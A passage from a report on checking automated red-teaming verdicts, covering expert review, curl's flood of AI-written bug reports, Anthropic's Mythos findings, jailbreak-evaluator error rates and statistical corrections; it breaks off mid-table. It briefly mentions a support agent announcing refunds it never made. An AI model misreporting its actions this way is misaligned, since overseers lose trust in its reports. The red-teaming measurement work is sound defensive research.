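Some replies need an expert to assess them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language-model judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team brought in specialists to assess content that neither it nor a model could evaluate. Scale AI also has cyber experts judge whether the software a coding agent built is dangerous.

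None of the four can decide what the shop allows, so the system's owner has to. Anthropic uses Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in ordinary open-source code, and pays six outside security firms to reproduce and rate the findings before reporting them to the software's maintainers. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

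That percentage includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model, the set of attacks it tries to resist. The three documented shortcomings in curl might therefore have counted as valid, though curl's team called them false positives. Anthropic warns that the firms can make mistakes and considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them by that date.

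### How much work does validation take?

At DEF CON, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days, according to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers' paper. A team of judges read every report by hand, and CSET says they worked nonstop all weekend.

curl offers a longer record, though again for ordinary software. In 2025 Stenberg estimated that each security report occupied three or four people for anywhere from 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. Even at the low end, reviewing the 232 critical findings from Dreadnode's three-hour scan of Llama Scout would take 348 hours, nine times the estimate based on ten minutes each. Checking a chat reply is often quicker than checking a flaw in C code, so the comparison is rough.

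False reports accounted for much of curl's work in 2025. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one vulnerability. Stenberg blamed careless use of AI for a large part of the drop. A bad report usually takes only a few minutes to dismiss, but a long, well-argued one takes much longer because a reviewer has to find the error in the argument. Language models made such reports easy to write. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

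The reports then improved, but reviewing them was no less work. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, while reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all of them now involved AI, and some were detailed duplicates of one another. On one day in May the team received 18 reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, email of May 18, 2026). In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week's review and handed over 22 more issues. By June 12 the team was treating one of these as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, email of June 12, 2026).

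A true report can take more work than a false one because, after verifying it, the curl team has to write a fix, trace when the flaw entered the code, publish an advisory and keep the reporter informed. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, writes that he was spending almost all his days on this work and was worried about his teammates. The team then refused new vulnerability reports for all of July, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls possibly its best project decision in a long while. The backlog the team had feared did not appear. Seven reports arrived in the first week of August, and Stenberg wrote in an email on August 8, 2026 that one of them was a confirmed vulnerability.

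A scanner with fewer false positives does not necessarily save time. If it also finds more real failures, its users may need more people than before.

### Is the expert's verdict the truth?

Experts can change their minds about a finding, so the engineer's labels, which have so far served as the truth for measuring the scanner, may change too. Stenberg founded curl and has worked on it for almost 30 years. One Friday in April 2026, he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for its next release and then decided that it was just a bug, according to his email of April 18, 2026.

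Reviewers also disagree, especially about harm. CSET found after DEF CON that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm was still deeply subjective in many cases. Oathout and colleagues warn that without written scoring rules, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the model's severity ratings of ordinary software flaws with those of human contractors. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of each other in 98%, so the measured agreement depends on how close a match is required. Agreement about severity doesn't measure how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that the public still didn't know that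 rate.

A larger sample followed in May, by which time reviewers, almost all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but that reviewers confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model's precision therefore depends on whether a finding only has to be real or must also be as serious as the model's rating implied.

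Reviewers downgraded 31% of the real findings to a severity below high. That is hard to reconcile with the April result, in which only 11% of ratings differed at all. The first 198 reports may have been clearer cases, or the firms may have applied stricter standards than the first contractors. The larger sample is better evidence, but it covers only findings that the model had rated near the top of the scale, where a rating has more room to be too high than too low. Because severity is a judgement, neither comparison can establish which ratings were correct.

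Fatigue could make human labels worse. Reviewers of AI output may also read a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away and providing mental health support. The accounts from curl and Microsoft are evidence that reviewers are strained, but neither organization measured whether tired reviewers make more mistakes.

A reviewer may also defer to the machine. If she first sees "critical: jailbreak succeeded", followed by a fluent explanation, she may look for reasons to agree. This could have inflated the 89% agreement in April. Carlini and colleagues report the figure but don't say whether the contractors had seen the model's rating before choosing their own. If they had, the figure shows only that they rarely objected to the model's rating.

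The remedy is blind labelling, in which the reviewer records her verdict before she sees the scanner's. This takes almost no work, since the engineer only has to hide a column. But if the reviewer works only from the hit log, she still knows the scanner's verdict, because the scanner flagged everything in it. Attempts that the scanner scored as failures have to be mixed in.

Scale AI's graders score the request before they read the response, because a harmless response makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. This order keeps their judgement of the response from influencing their judgement of the request. A team could use it and also hide the machine's verdict from the graders.

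Blind labelling hides the judge's explanation, which can be useful because it may identify the one tool call that matters in a very long log. The engineer can still use the explanation if she labels blind first, then reads it and looks again wherever she and the judge disagree. She should save both of her verdicts, or nobody will be able to tell how often the explanation changed her mind. Blinding also can't correct a bad rule, such as one that counts every announced refund as a payment.

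### What can a machine verify?

Parts of validation don't need a person, especially when a successful attack leaves a trace that software can check. Memory errors in ordinary programs are the clearest case. AddressSanitizer detects when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and Carlini and colleagues say it separates real memory bugs from imagined ones perfectly. They had sent 112 bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and every one was real.

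The shop can build similar checks for its agent. It can create a fake customer whose address contains a unique string, then search every outgoing email for that string. It can also compare the payment records before and after each attempt and flag any refund above $20 that has no staff approval. That comparison would have exposed the five imaginary refunds in seconds. The checks could also catch some evaluator misses among the 940 attempts that the scanner scored as failures, which the engineer would rarely have time to read.

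But a missing trace does not prove that an attack failed, because an exact search would miss the planted address if the agent translated or paraphrased it. A trace can also be harmless, since the fake customer is entitled to receive her own address. Somebody has to write down which data flows are forbidden, because the software can look only for those.

Models can do some of this judging too. Carlini and colleagues gave each bug report to a second Mythos agent and asked whether the bug was real and interesting, which filtered out valid but trivial ones. A model that had read curl's documentation carefully might also have filtered out the three documented shortcomings. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the Cloudflare team's impression is that its false-positive rate is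 better than that of human testers.

The best argument for machine verification may be that the alternative is often no check at all. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that, in May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. By November, outside firms had reviewed more than three times as many as in May, but the list had grown to 37,966 and they had still covered only about a sixth of it. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review, and promised to announce any change beforehand.

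Machine verification helps least when the harm is in the text itself. If a model gives a partly useful answer to a question about a weapon, there is no database change or planted secret in an email for a program to detect. Another model can judge the answer, but its judgement is less reliable in specialised fields, so an expert still has to read it.

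## How often are automated verdicts wrong?

Researchers measure how often an evaluator is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same responses. Brokman and colleagues did this in 2024 for garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which tests models that write code. They ran the four scanners against four models and labelled 1,045 attacks by hand. All four scanners made errors. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, for one group of garak's attacks on Cohere's Command R.

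Both text rules and language-model judges made mistakes. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it missed a response offering to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the model had left out a colon. A language-model judge identified harmful information in a response but scored the attack as failed because the response also contained a refusal. For some of its tests, Giskard uses a separate model to write the requirements that replies must meet. One requirement was that replies include a way to report problems. A flat refusal to help with hacking didn't include one, so the judge counted it as a successful attack.

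These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the scanners have changed since 2024. Brokman and colleagues also left out responses with ambiguous outcomes, which probably made the evaluators look better than they would in an ordinary scan. They tested each scanner on its own attacks, so a scanner with easier attacks could seem to have a better evaluator. They also reported a single error figure for false positives and misses combined. Later studies have counted the two separately, included harder cases and tested several evaluators on the same responses.

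### FAR.AI's check of its own evaluator

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ranks leading models by how well they resist jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how it checked the evaluator behind the ranking. The attacks ask for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. GPT-5.4-mini then gives each response three scores between 0 and 1:

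- **Compliance** measures how helpfully the response fulfils the harmful request. It must reach 0.75.
- **Relevance** measures how well the response addresses the attacker's original goal. It must also reach 0.75.
- **Rubric fulfilment** measures how much of a list of harmful content the response contains. It must reach 0.5. The bar is lower because the lists are broad and a response can be harmful without covering everything.

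An attack counts as successful only if it passes all three. This should keep false positives down, but it also makes misses more likely, because one low score is enough to reject a real success.

FAR.AI tested the evaluator on 600 responses. Of these, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the evaluator had flagged roughly half of them as successful jailbreaks. The other 200 were drawn at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were rarely jailbroken. The sampling method affects the measured error rates. Five members of FAR.AI's red team each labelled the same ten practice examples, compared their results, refined their instructions and divided up the 600 responses. They counted a response as a jailbreak if it gave specific, usable guidance towards the original goal, even if it opened with a refusal. A second person labelled 20% of the responses, and the two sets of labels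 had a kappa of 0.80.

The evaluator and the human labellers disagreed on 84 responses. The evaluator had flagged ten as jailbreaks that the labellers considered failures, and had missed 74 that they considered successes. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They reversed 18 of the human labels, so about a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors were labelling errors. Sixteen of the 74 apparent misses were not jailbreaks, and two of the ten apparent false positives were.

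The second look lowered the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% (8 of 354 failed attacks) and the share of real successes missed from 28.5% to 23.6% (58 of 246). The final rates vary by domain:

| Domain | False-positive rate (95% interval) | Real successes missed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.0% (0.0–4.0%) | 11.4% (5.0–24.0%) |
| Chemical | 7.6% (3.3–16.5%) | 19.0% (10.0–33.3%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% (0.6–7.7%) | 22.9% (13.3–36.5%) |
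| Explosives | 1.2% (0.2–6.4%) | 26.9% (16.8–40.3%) |
| Biological | 0.0% (0.0–16.1%) | 33.3% (22.7–45.9%) |
| **All** | **2.3% (1.1–4.4%)** | **23.6% (18.7–29.3%)** |

The difference in misses between cyber and biology is probably real, but chance could explain most of the smaller differences. The false-positive rate of zero in biology is based on only 20 failed attacks, so the true rate could be as high as 16%.

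Another problem is that reviewers reread only the disagreements, so the measured error could fall but not rise. They did not recheck the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the labeller had agreed, although both could have been wrong. If 18 of those labels (3.5%) were wrong, correcting them would have cancelled the whole improvement.

A miss rate of 24% matters for the ranking because FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if its evaluator scores it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the misses were spread evenly across successful responses, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the threshold. They probably aren't spread evenly, since ten jailbreaks did reach the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the count may leave out some jailbreaks that work on most requests.

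Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the error rates are similar. The miss rates were close for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%). But the sample contained no real successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show how often the evaluator would miss a successful jailbreak of those models.

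The labellers were also experts in red teaming, not in weapons. They checked whether a response was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether it was correct. Confidently worded instructions that would not work could therefore count as a real success.

### Six evaluators on the same responses

FAR.AI's error rates apply to one evaluator. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six that are common in jailbreak research. Five of them need a general-purpose language model as a judge, and Mu gave all five the same one, a version of Qwen modified not to refuse. Differences between those five therefore come mainly from their methods:

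- **JailbreakBench** asks the judge for one overall verdict.
- **JailbreakRadar** asks whether the response adds anything to the prompt, whether it provides or offers any of the requested information, and whether it is relevant.
- **StrongReject** screens out refusals, then rates how specific and convincing the rest are.
- **JADES** splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.
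- **JailMeter** extracts the relevant parts of the response and judges only those.

The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

Mu used two existing sets of human-labelled responses. One, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks. Recall is the share of real successes that an evaluator reports. Mu's published percentages imply the following counts for three of the evaluators.

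| Evaluator | Reported successes | Of which false | Real successes missed | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 87% | 92% | 3.9% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 81% | 89% | 5.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 65% | 75% | 11.7% |

The true attack success rate (ASR) in this set is 22%, and the three evaluators would report 23%, 24% and 26%. As in the shop's scan, the errors don't show in the totals. More than a third of the successes JailbreakBench reported were false, and it missed a quarter of the real ones.

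The other set, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from older models, including refusals. JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongReject on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse on both sets.

JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR, because the same paper introduced both. But it also did best on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the developers of a rival evaluator. Mu suggests that JADES and StrongReject do well because they break the judgement into smaller parts. That can't be the whole explanation, since JailbreakRadar also uses separate criteria and did poorly. Its criteria may be too generous, because a response can satisfy one of them by expressing willingness to help.

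### The responses that cause errors

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, looked at which kinds of response evaluators get wrong. They took 34 human-labelled responses of each of six kinds that evaluators tend to misclassify. They tested a text rule that counts any response without a standard refusal opening as a success. They also asked three small language models whether each response complied with the request, yes or no. The table gives the number of responses out of 34 that each evaluator scored as successful attacks, averaged over three runs for the models:

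| Kind of response | Did the attack succeed? | Text rule | Qwen judge | Ministral judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | No | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Specific refusal | No | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Incoherent text | No | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete answer | Yes | 34 | 7 | 11.3 | 25 |
| Substantive answer | Yes | 30 | 9 | 6 | 23.7 |

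The text rule counted every incoherent response as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusal. All three judges rejected the gibberish, but Gemma counted 13 generic refusals as successful attacks. Qwen and Ministral raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the real successes. The sample contains difficult kinds of response in equal numbers, so these are not the error rates to expect from an ordinary scan.

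Davis and colleagues also used 1,361 responses from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a more natural mix in which 291 attacks (21%) had succeeded. The text rule detected 278 of the 291 but also counted 716 failed attacks as successes, which would put the attack success rate (ASR) at 73%. The Qwen judge detected only ten real successes and would put the ASR at about 1%. The Gemma judge would put it at about 20%, close to the true 21%, even though it missed 44% of the real successes and 39% of the successes it reported were false.

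As an alternative, the paper proposes working backwards from the response. A model that sees only the response writes the request that the response would answer. A second query produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something slightly different. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and decides which one, if either, asks for the same thing as the original. If it picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons, the attack counts as successful.

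On the StrongREJECT responses, this method had 63% to 68% precision and 57% to 70% recall, depending on the model. It found more real successes than the simple yes/no question did with any of the three models, but it missed at least 30% of them. Incomplete answers cause many of the misses, because a response can be harmful without containing enough to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues warn against using the method alone to certify that a model is safe.

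The final experiment used each of the three models as the judge in published attacks. For one attack, the reported ASR was 6% with Qwen and 88% with Gemma, based on 50 attempts each. The judge also guided the attack while it ran, so the responses differed as well as the verdicts. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the true rate is unknown, but a reader who saw only the 6% would reach a very different conclusion about the target from one who saw only the 88%.

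### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about how to calculate error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, based on 270 human-labelled responses. Both figures are percentages of all 270 responses. Calculated in the usual way, with false positives as a share of actual negatives and false negatives as a share of actual positives, both rates are about 13%.

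Judges with similar agreement rates can also make very different errors. FAR.AI's evaluator agreed with its human labels on 89.0% of responses, with eight false positives and 58 missed successes. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, agreed on 90.8%, with 43 false positives and three missed successes. It often flagged harmless responses because of their topic. FAR.AI's evaluator therefore tends to understate the ASR when many attacks succeed, while the *SARSteer* judge overstates it. Two judges can err in opposite directions even on the same human labels. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge made far fewer false positives but agreed less with the human labels overall.

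Studies also define success differently, especially when a model partly complies. Mu counts a partly successful jailbreak in JailbreakQR as a success. FAR.AI's labellers rejected generic or hedged answers, and JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete one. The same verdict on an answer that gives the attacker half of what they wanted could therefore be correct in one study and a false positive or a miss in another.

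The choice of judge model can matter even more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three language-model judges on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench. The judges' precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it found nearly all the successful jailbreaks but also raised more false alarms.

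The StrongReject method had a recall of 89% in Mu's test on JailMeter-Eva, but only 18% to 25% when Davis and colleagues used it with small models on the StrongREJECT responses. The judge model is a likely cause, but the responses also differed, and the thresholds may have differed too. Davis and colleagues chose 0.5 because they found no threshold in the original method, while Mu reports using a released one.

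Error rates also depend on the domain. The share of real successes that FAR.AI's evaluator missed was almost three times as large in biology as in cyber. Erez and colleagues' comparison of garak's evaluators also found wide variation between attack categories. A team can't assume that another study's error rate applies to its own scan unless the scan uses the same judge and definition of success on similar material.

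### When real successes are rare

An evaluator with fixed error rates becomes less precise as the system gets safer, as the shop's scan showed. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a scan produces 10,000 responses, and the evaluator has a false-positive rate of 2% and catches 75% of real successes. These rates are close to FAR.AI's. If p is the share of attacks that really succeed, then:

precision = 0.75p / (0.75p + 0.02(1 − p))

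The result is very different for a well-defended system, where 1% of attacks succeed, and a weak one, where 30% do:

| | Well-defended system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 3,000 |
| Real successes reported | 75 | 2,250 |
| False successes reported | 198 | 140 |
| **Precision** | **27%** | **94%** |
| Reported ASR | 2.7% | 23.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most attacks on the well-defended system fail and any failed attack can be wrongly counted as a success. But there are far fewer real successes. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is almost three times too high for the well-defended system and about a fifth too low for the weak one, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is.

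Uncertainty about the false-positive rate also matters more for the well-defended system. Across FAR.AI's interval for that rate, 1.1% to 4.4%, precision ranges from 88% to 97% for the weak system and from 15% to 41% for the well-defended one.

FAR.AI's data contain a small example of this effect. Its evaluator had similar false-positive rates on GPT-5.5 (2.0%) and Grok 4.3 (3.0%). But both of the GPT-5.5 responses it flagged were false positives, while 124 of the 126 Grok responses it flagged were real jailbreaks.

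Human labellers who make occasional mistakes will also produce mostly false alarms if there are almost no real jailbreaks to find. On the first pass, FAR.AI's labellers marked five of the 100 GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, and the blind second review reversed all five.

In practice, the false-positive rate may fall as a system improves, because clearer refusals leave the evaluator with fewer confusing responses to judge. FAR.AI found two false positives in 200 failed attacks on the two stronger models and six in 154 on the two weaker ones, which fits this pattern, though the numbers are too small to be sure. But a modest fall would not raise the well-defended system's precision to the weak system's 94%. That would require the false-positive rate to drop from 2% to about 0.05%, or one false positive in every 2,000 failed attacks.

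The same scanner's alerts will therefore usually be less trustworthy for a better-defended system, but the responses it doesn't flag will be more trustworthy. About one in ten unflagged responses from the weak system is a real success that the evaluator missed, compared with about one in 390 from the well-defended system.

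## Which results should people check, and how many?

It makes sense to check the alerts first, because each one may be a failure that needs fixing. Suppose the shop's engineer runs a larger scan of the support agent, and the evaluator flags 400 of 10,000 responses as successful attacks, a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 4.0%. If she reads all 400 and confirms 360, she knows that the scanner's precision is 90% and that at least 3.6% of the attacks worked.

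She still doesn't know how many successful attacks the evaluator missed. The other 9,600 responses could contain none or a thousand, and the 400 alerts would look the same either way. To estimate the number, she has to read some of the attacks that the evaluator scored as failures.

### A sample in two parts

Suppose she has time to check 600 responses instead. She randomly picks 200 flagged responses and 400 unflagged ones. Her reviewers confirm 180 of the 200 and find eight real successes among the 400.

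She can't simply add these up. That would give 188 successes in 600 responses, or 31%, because flagged responses make up a third of her sample but only 4% of the scan. She has to scale up each group separately:

| | Responses in the scan | Checked | Real successes found | Estimated real successes in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 360 |
| **Unflagged** | 9,600 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 192 |
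| **Total** | 10,000 | 600 | | 552 |

The estimated ASR is 5.5%, compared with the 4.0% the scanner reported. Only 2% of the unflagged responses are real successes, but there are so many unflagged responses that the evaluator missed about 35% of all real successes.

Because the sample of 400 unflagged responses contained only eight missed successes, the estimate for the whole group is imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for percentages that works well with small counts, runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, or 98 to 374 missed successes among all 9,600 unflagged responses. The same interval for the flagged group gives 340 to 374 real successes, a range about one-eighth as wide. Together, the two intervals put the ASR between about 4.6% and 7.3%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged group.

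Reading the other 200 alerts would therefore hardly narrow the range. Reading 200 more unflagged responses would narrow it to about 4.7% to 6.9%, if 2% of those were also real successes. To halve the uncertainty, she would need to read about 1,600 unflagged responses in total.

Whether that is worth the time depends on the ASR above which the shop would withdraw the agent. If that limit is 10%, 600 reviews are enough, but they aren't if it is 5%, because the range includes 5%.

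Labelling mistakes also matter more in the unflagged group. Each response she checks there represents 24 in the scan, so one wrong label moves the estimated ASR by 0.24 percentage points. FAR.AI's relabelling showed that such mistakes happen. A second reviewer should relabel the eight successes blind, mixed with some of the other 392 responses so that the estimate can rise as well as fall.

### Samples balanced on the evaluator's verdict

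The engineer's estimate is sound because she weighted the two groups by their size in the scan. FAR.AI, which reported that its evaluator missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, doesn't seem to have done this.

Timm and colleagues balanced their 400 Grok and Gemini responses between flagged and unflagged ones. Judging from their final counts, 188 of the 194 flagged responses were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. They report the miss rate as the raw fraction, 58 of the 246 real jailbreaks, and mention no reweighting to match the mix of verdicts in the full test.

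A sample like this gives a fair estimate of the share of flagged responses that were flagged correctly (97%) and the share of unflagged responses that should have been flagged (28%). But it can't give the miss rate on its own, because that also depends on the share of all responses the evaluator leaves unflagged, and the researchers fixed that share in the sample when they balanced it.

A hypothetical case, which is not a result from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evaluator flags only 10% of the responses in a full test, and the 97% and 28% still hold:

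| | FAR.AI's balanced sample | Hypothetical test, per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, real success | 188 | 97 |
| Flagged, not a success | 6 | 3 |
| Unflagged, real success | 58 | 253 |
| Unflagged, not a success | 148 | 647 |
| **Share of real successes missed** | **24%** | **72%** |
| **False-positive rate** | **3.9%** | **0.5%** |

The 72% is probably too high for a real test of this kind. If the evaluator flags few responses, more of the unflagged ones are likely to be plain refusals, so fewer than 28% of them would be real successes. The 24% isn't a reliable estimate of the miss rate in the full test either. FAR.AI could calculate a better estimate without labelling more responses, because it already has the evaluator's verdict on every one. It would only need to weight the existing labels by how common each verdict was for each model, domain and set of requests.

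### Correcting a reported rate

If the engineer knows how often her evaluator makes each kind of error, she can correct a reported attack success rate without reading more responses. The reported rate includes both the real successes that the evaluator detects and the failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

reported ASR = true ASR × detection rate + (1 − true ASR) × false-positive rate

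The detection rate is what the jailbreak studies call recall. Solving for the true ASR gives:

true ASR = (reported ASR − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

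The engineer's two-part sample implies a detection rate of 65.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.42%. Putting these rates into the formula returns the 5.5% she already had, because that figure comes from the same labels. The formula is useful for later scans. If next month's scan reports 3.0%, the corrected ASR is (3.0 − 0.42) / (65.2 − 0.42), or about 4.0%.

The correction works badly when the detection rate is close to the false-positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them. If the evaluator flags 25% of real successes and 15% of failed attacks, an error of one point in the reported ASR becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

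Correcting for a judge's error rates can also produce impossible results when those rates are estimated from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

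Well-defended systems are especially prone to this. In the earlier example of such a system, the scanner reported an ASR of 2.7% when the true ASR was 1%. With the exact false-positive rate of 2%, the correction gives the true 1%. But FAR.AI's interval for its false-positive rate ran from 1.1% to 4.4%. At 1.1% the corrected ASR would be 2.2%, and at 4.4% it would be negative.

The hardest problem to spot is the use of an error rate measured on a different system. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of real successes changes, provided the judge treats real successes the same way in both sets of responses, and likewise real failures. If that condition held for every model a team tests, the team could measure its judge's error rates once and reuse them.

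Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that shortcut on exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma. Its detection rate, here the share of correct answers that it accepted, exceeded its false-positive rate by only 9 points for Gemma but by 38 for Qwen. Fiedler then estimated how far Gemma was ahead of Qwen in accuracy:

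| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer worse, and its interval did not reveal the problem. Using a separate error rate for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, even though the two models were almost tied and the judge's error rates for them were not clearly different.

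These were judgements about exam answers, not attacks, but the shop could have the same problem. If it replaces the model behind its agent, the new model may word its refusals or leak information differently, and the judge's error rates from last month may no longer apply. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting the gap between the judge's detection rate and its false-positive rate. If the gap is small, or differs a lot between models, the report should make a weaker claim.

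### Combining many verdicts with few labels

Another method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the simplest version. A team takes the evaluator's reported rate for the whole scan, has people label a random sample, and subtracts the evaluator's average overcount in that sample:

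estimated ASR = reported ASR − (evaluator's ASR in the sample − human ASR in the sample)

Suppose the engineer draws 600 responses at random from the whole scan. The evaluator flagged 24 of them, but people who check all 600 find 33 real successes. The evaluator has undercounted by nine, or 1.5 percentage points, so PPI gives 4.0% + 1.5% = 5.5%.

Here the human labels alone would also give 5.5%. PPI helps when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the sample had happened to include six more real successes that the evaluator flagged, it would contain 30 flagged responses and 39 real successes, and the human labels alone would give 6.5%. But the evaluator's undercount would still be nine, so PPI would still give 5.5%.

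PPI needs a random sample, though. If the engineer used only her 200 checked alerts, she would find that the evaluator had overcounted by ten percentage points, and PPI would give an ASR of −6%.

The simplest version can also do worse than using the human labels alone. Its uncertainty grows with the number of responses on which the evaluator's verdicts differ from the human labels. When real successes are very rare, even a few false positives can add more noise than the extra verdicts remove. A refinement called PPI++ gives the evaluator's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly, and Fiedler notes that it uses only the human labels if the evaluator is useless. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

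Chen and colleagues show that PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction when people label a random sample of the same responses. For yes/no verdicts and large samples, the best version of PPI++ is as precise as weighting the failure rates of the flagged and unflagged groups by group size, so the engineer's two-part table provides most of the benefit with simple arithmetic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, by constrained maximum likelihood.

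Often the shop doesn't need an exact ASR, only good evidence that it is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test first converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the reported rate. With the engineer's error rates, a true ASR of 5% would appear in the scan as about 3.7%, so the scanner's 4.0% doesn't meet a 5% limit even though it is below 5%.

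The test then lowers the limit further to allow for chance in both the scan and the human labels used to estimate the error rates. If the engineer had labelled 600 random responses and wanted at most a 5% risk of wrongly passing the agent, the scanner would have to report less than about 2.8% for the agent to pass, which corresponds to a true ASR of about 3.7%. With an ordinary test on the 600 human labels alone, the agent would pass at about 3.5%, so the 10,000 machine verdicts hardly help in this case.

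Lee and colleagues also found that corrected verdicts don't always give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected estimate was less precise for all seven language-model judges they tried. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected estimate from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts was more precise.

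Their formula also implies that judges need to be more accurate when successes are rare. If half of all attacks succeed, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to be right about 85% of the time before the correction improves on human labels alone. If 5% succeed, it has to be right about 96% of the time.

### How to spend 600 reviews

The table compares ways the engineer could choose 600 responses to check. The margins are approximate and assume that 90% of the flagged responses and 2% of the unflagged ones are real successes. They apply only to this scan's ASR, so they don't account for attacks that the scanner never tried.

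| Responses checked | 95% margin for the ASR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
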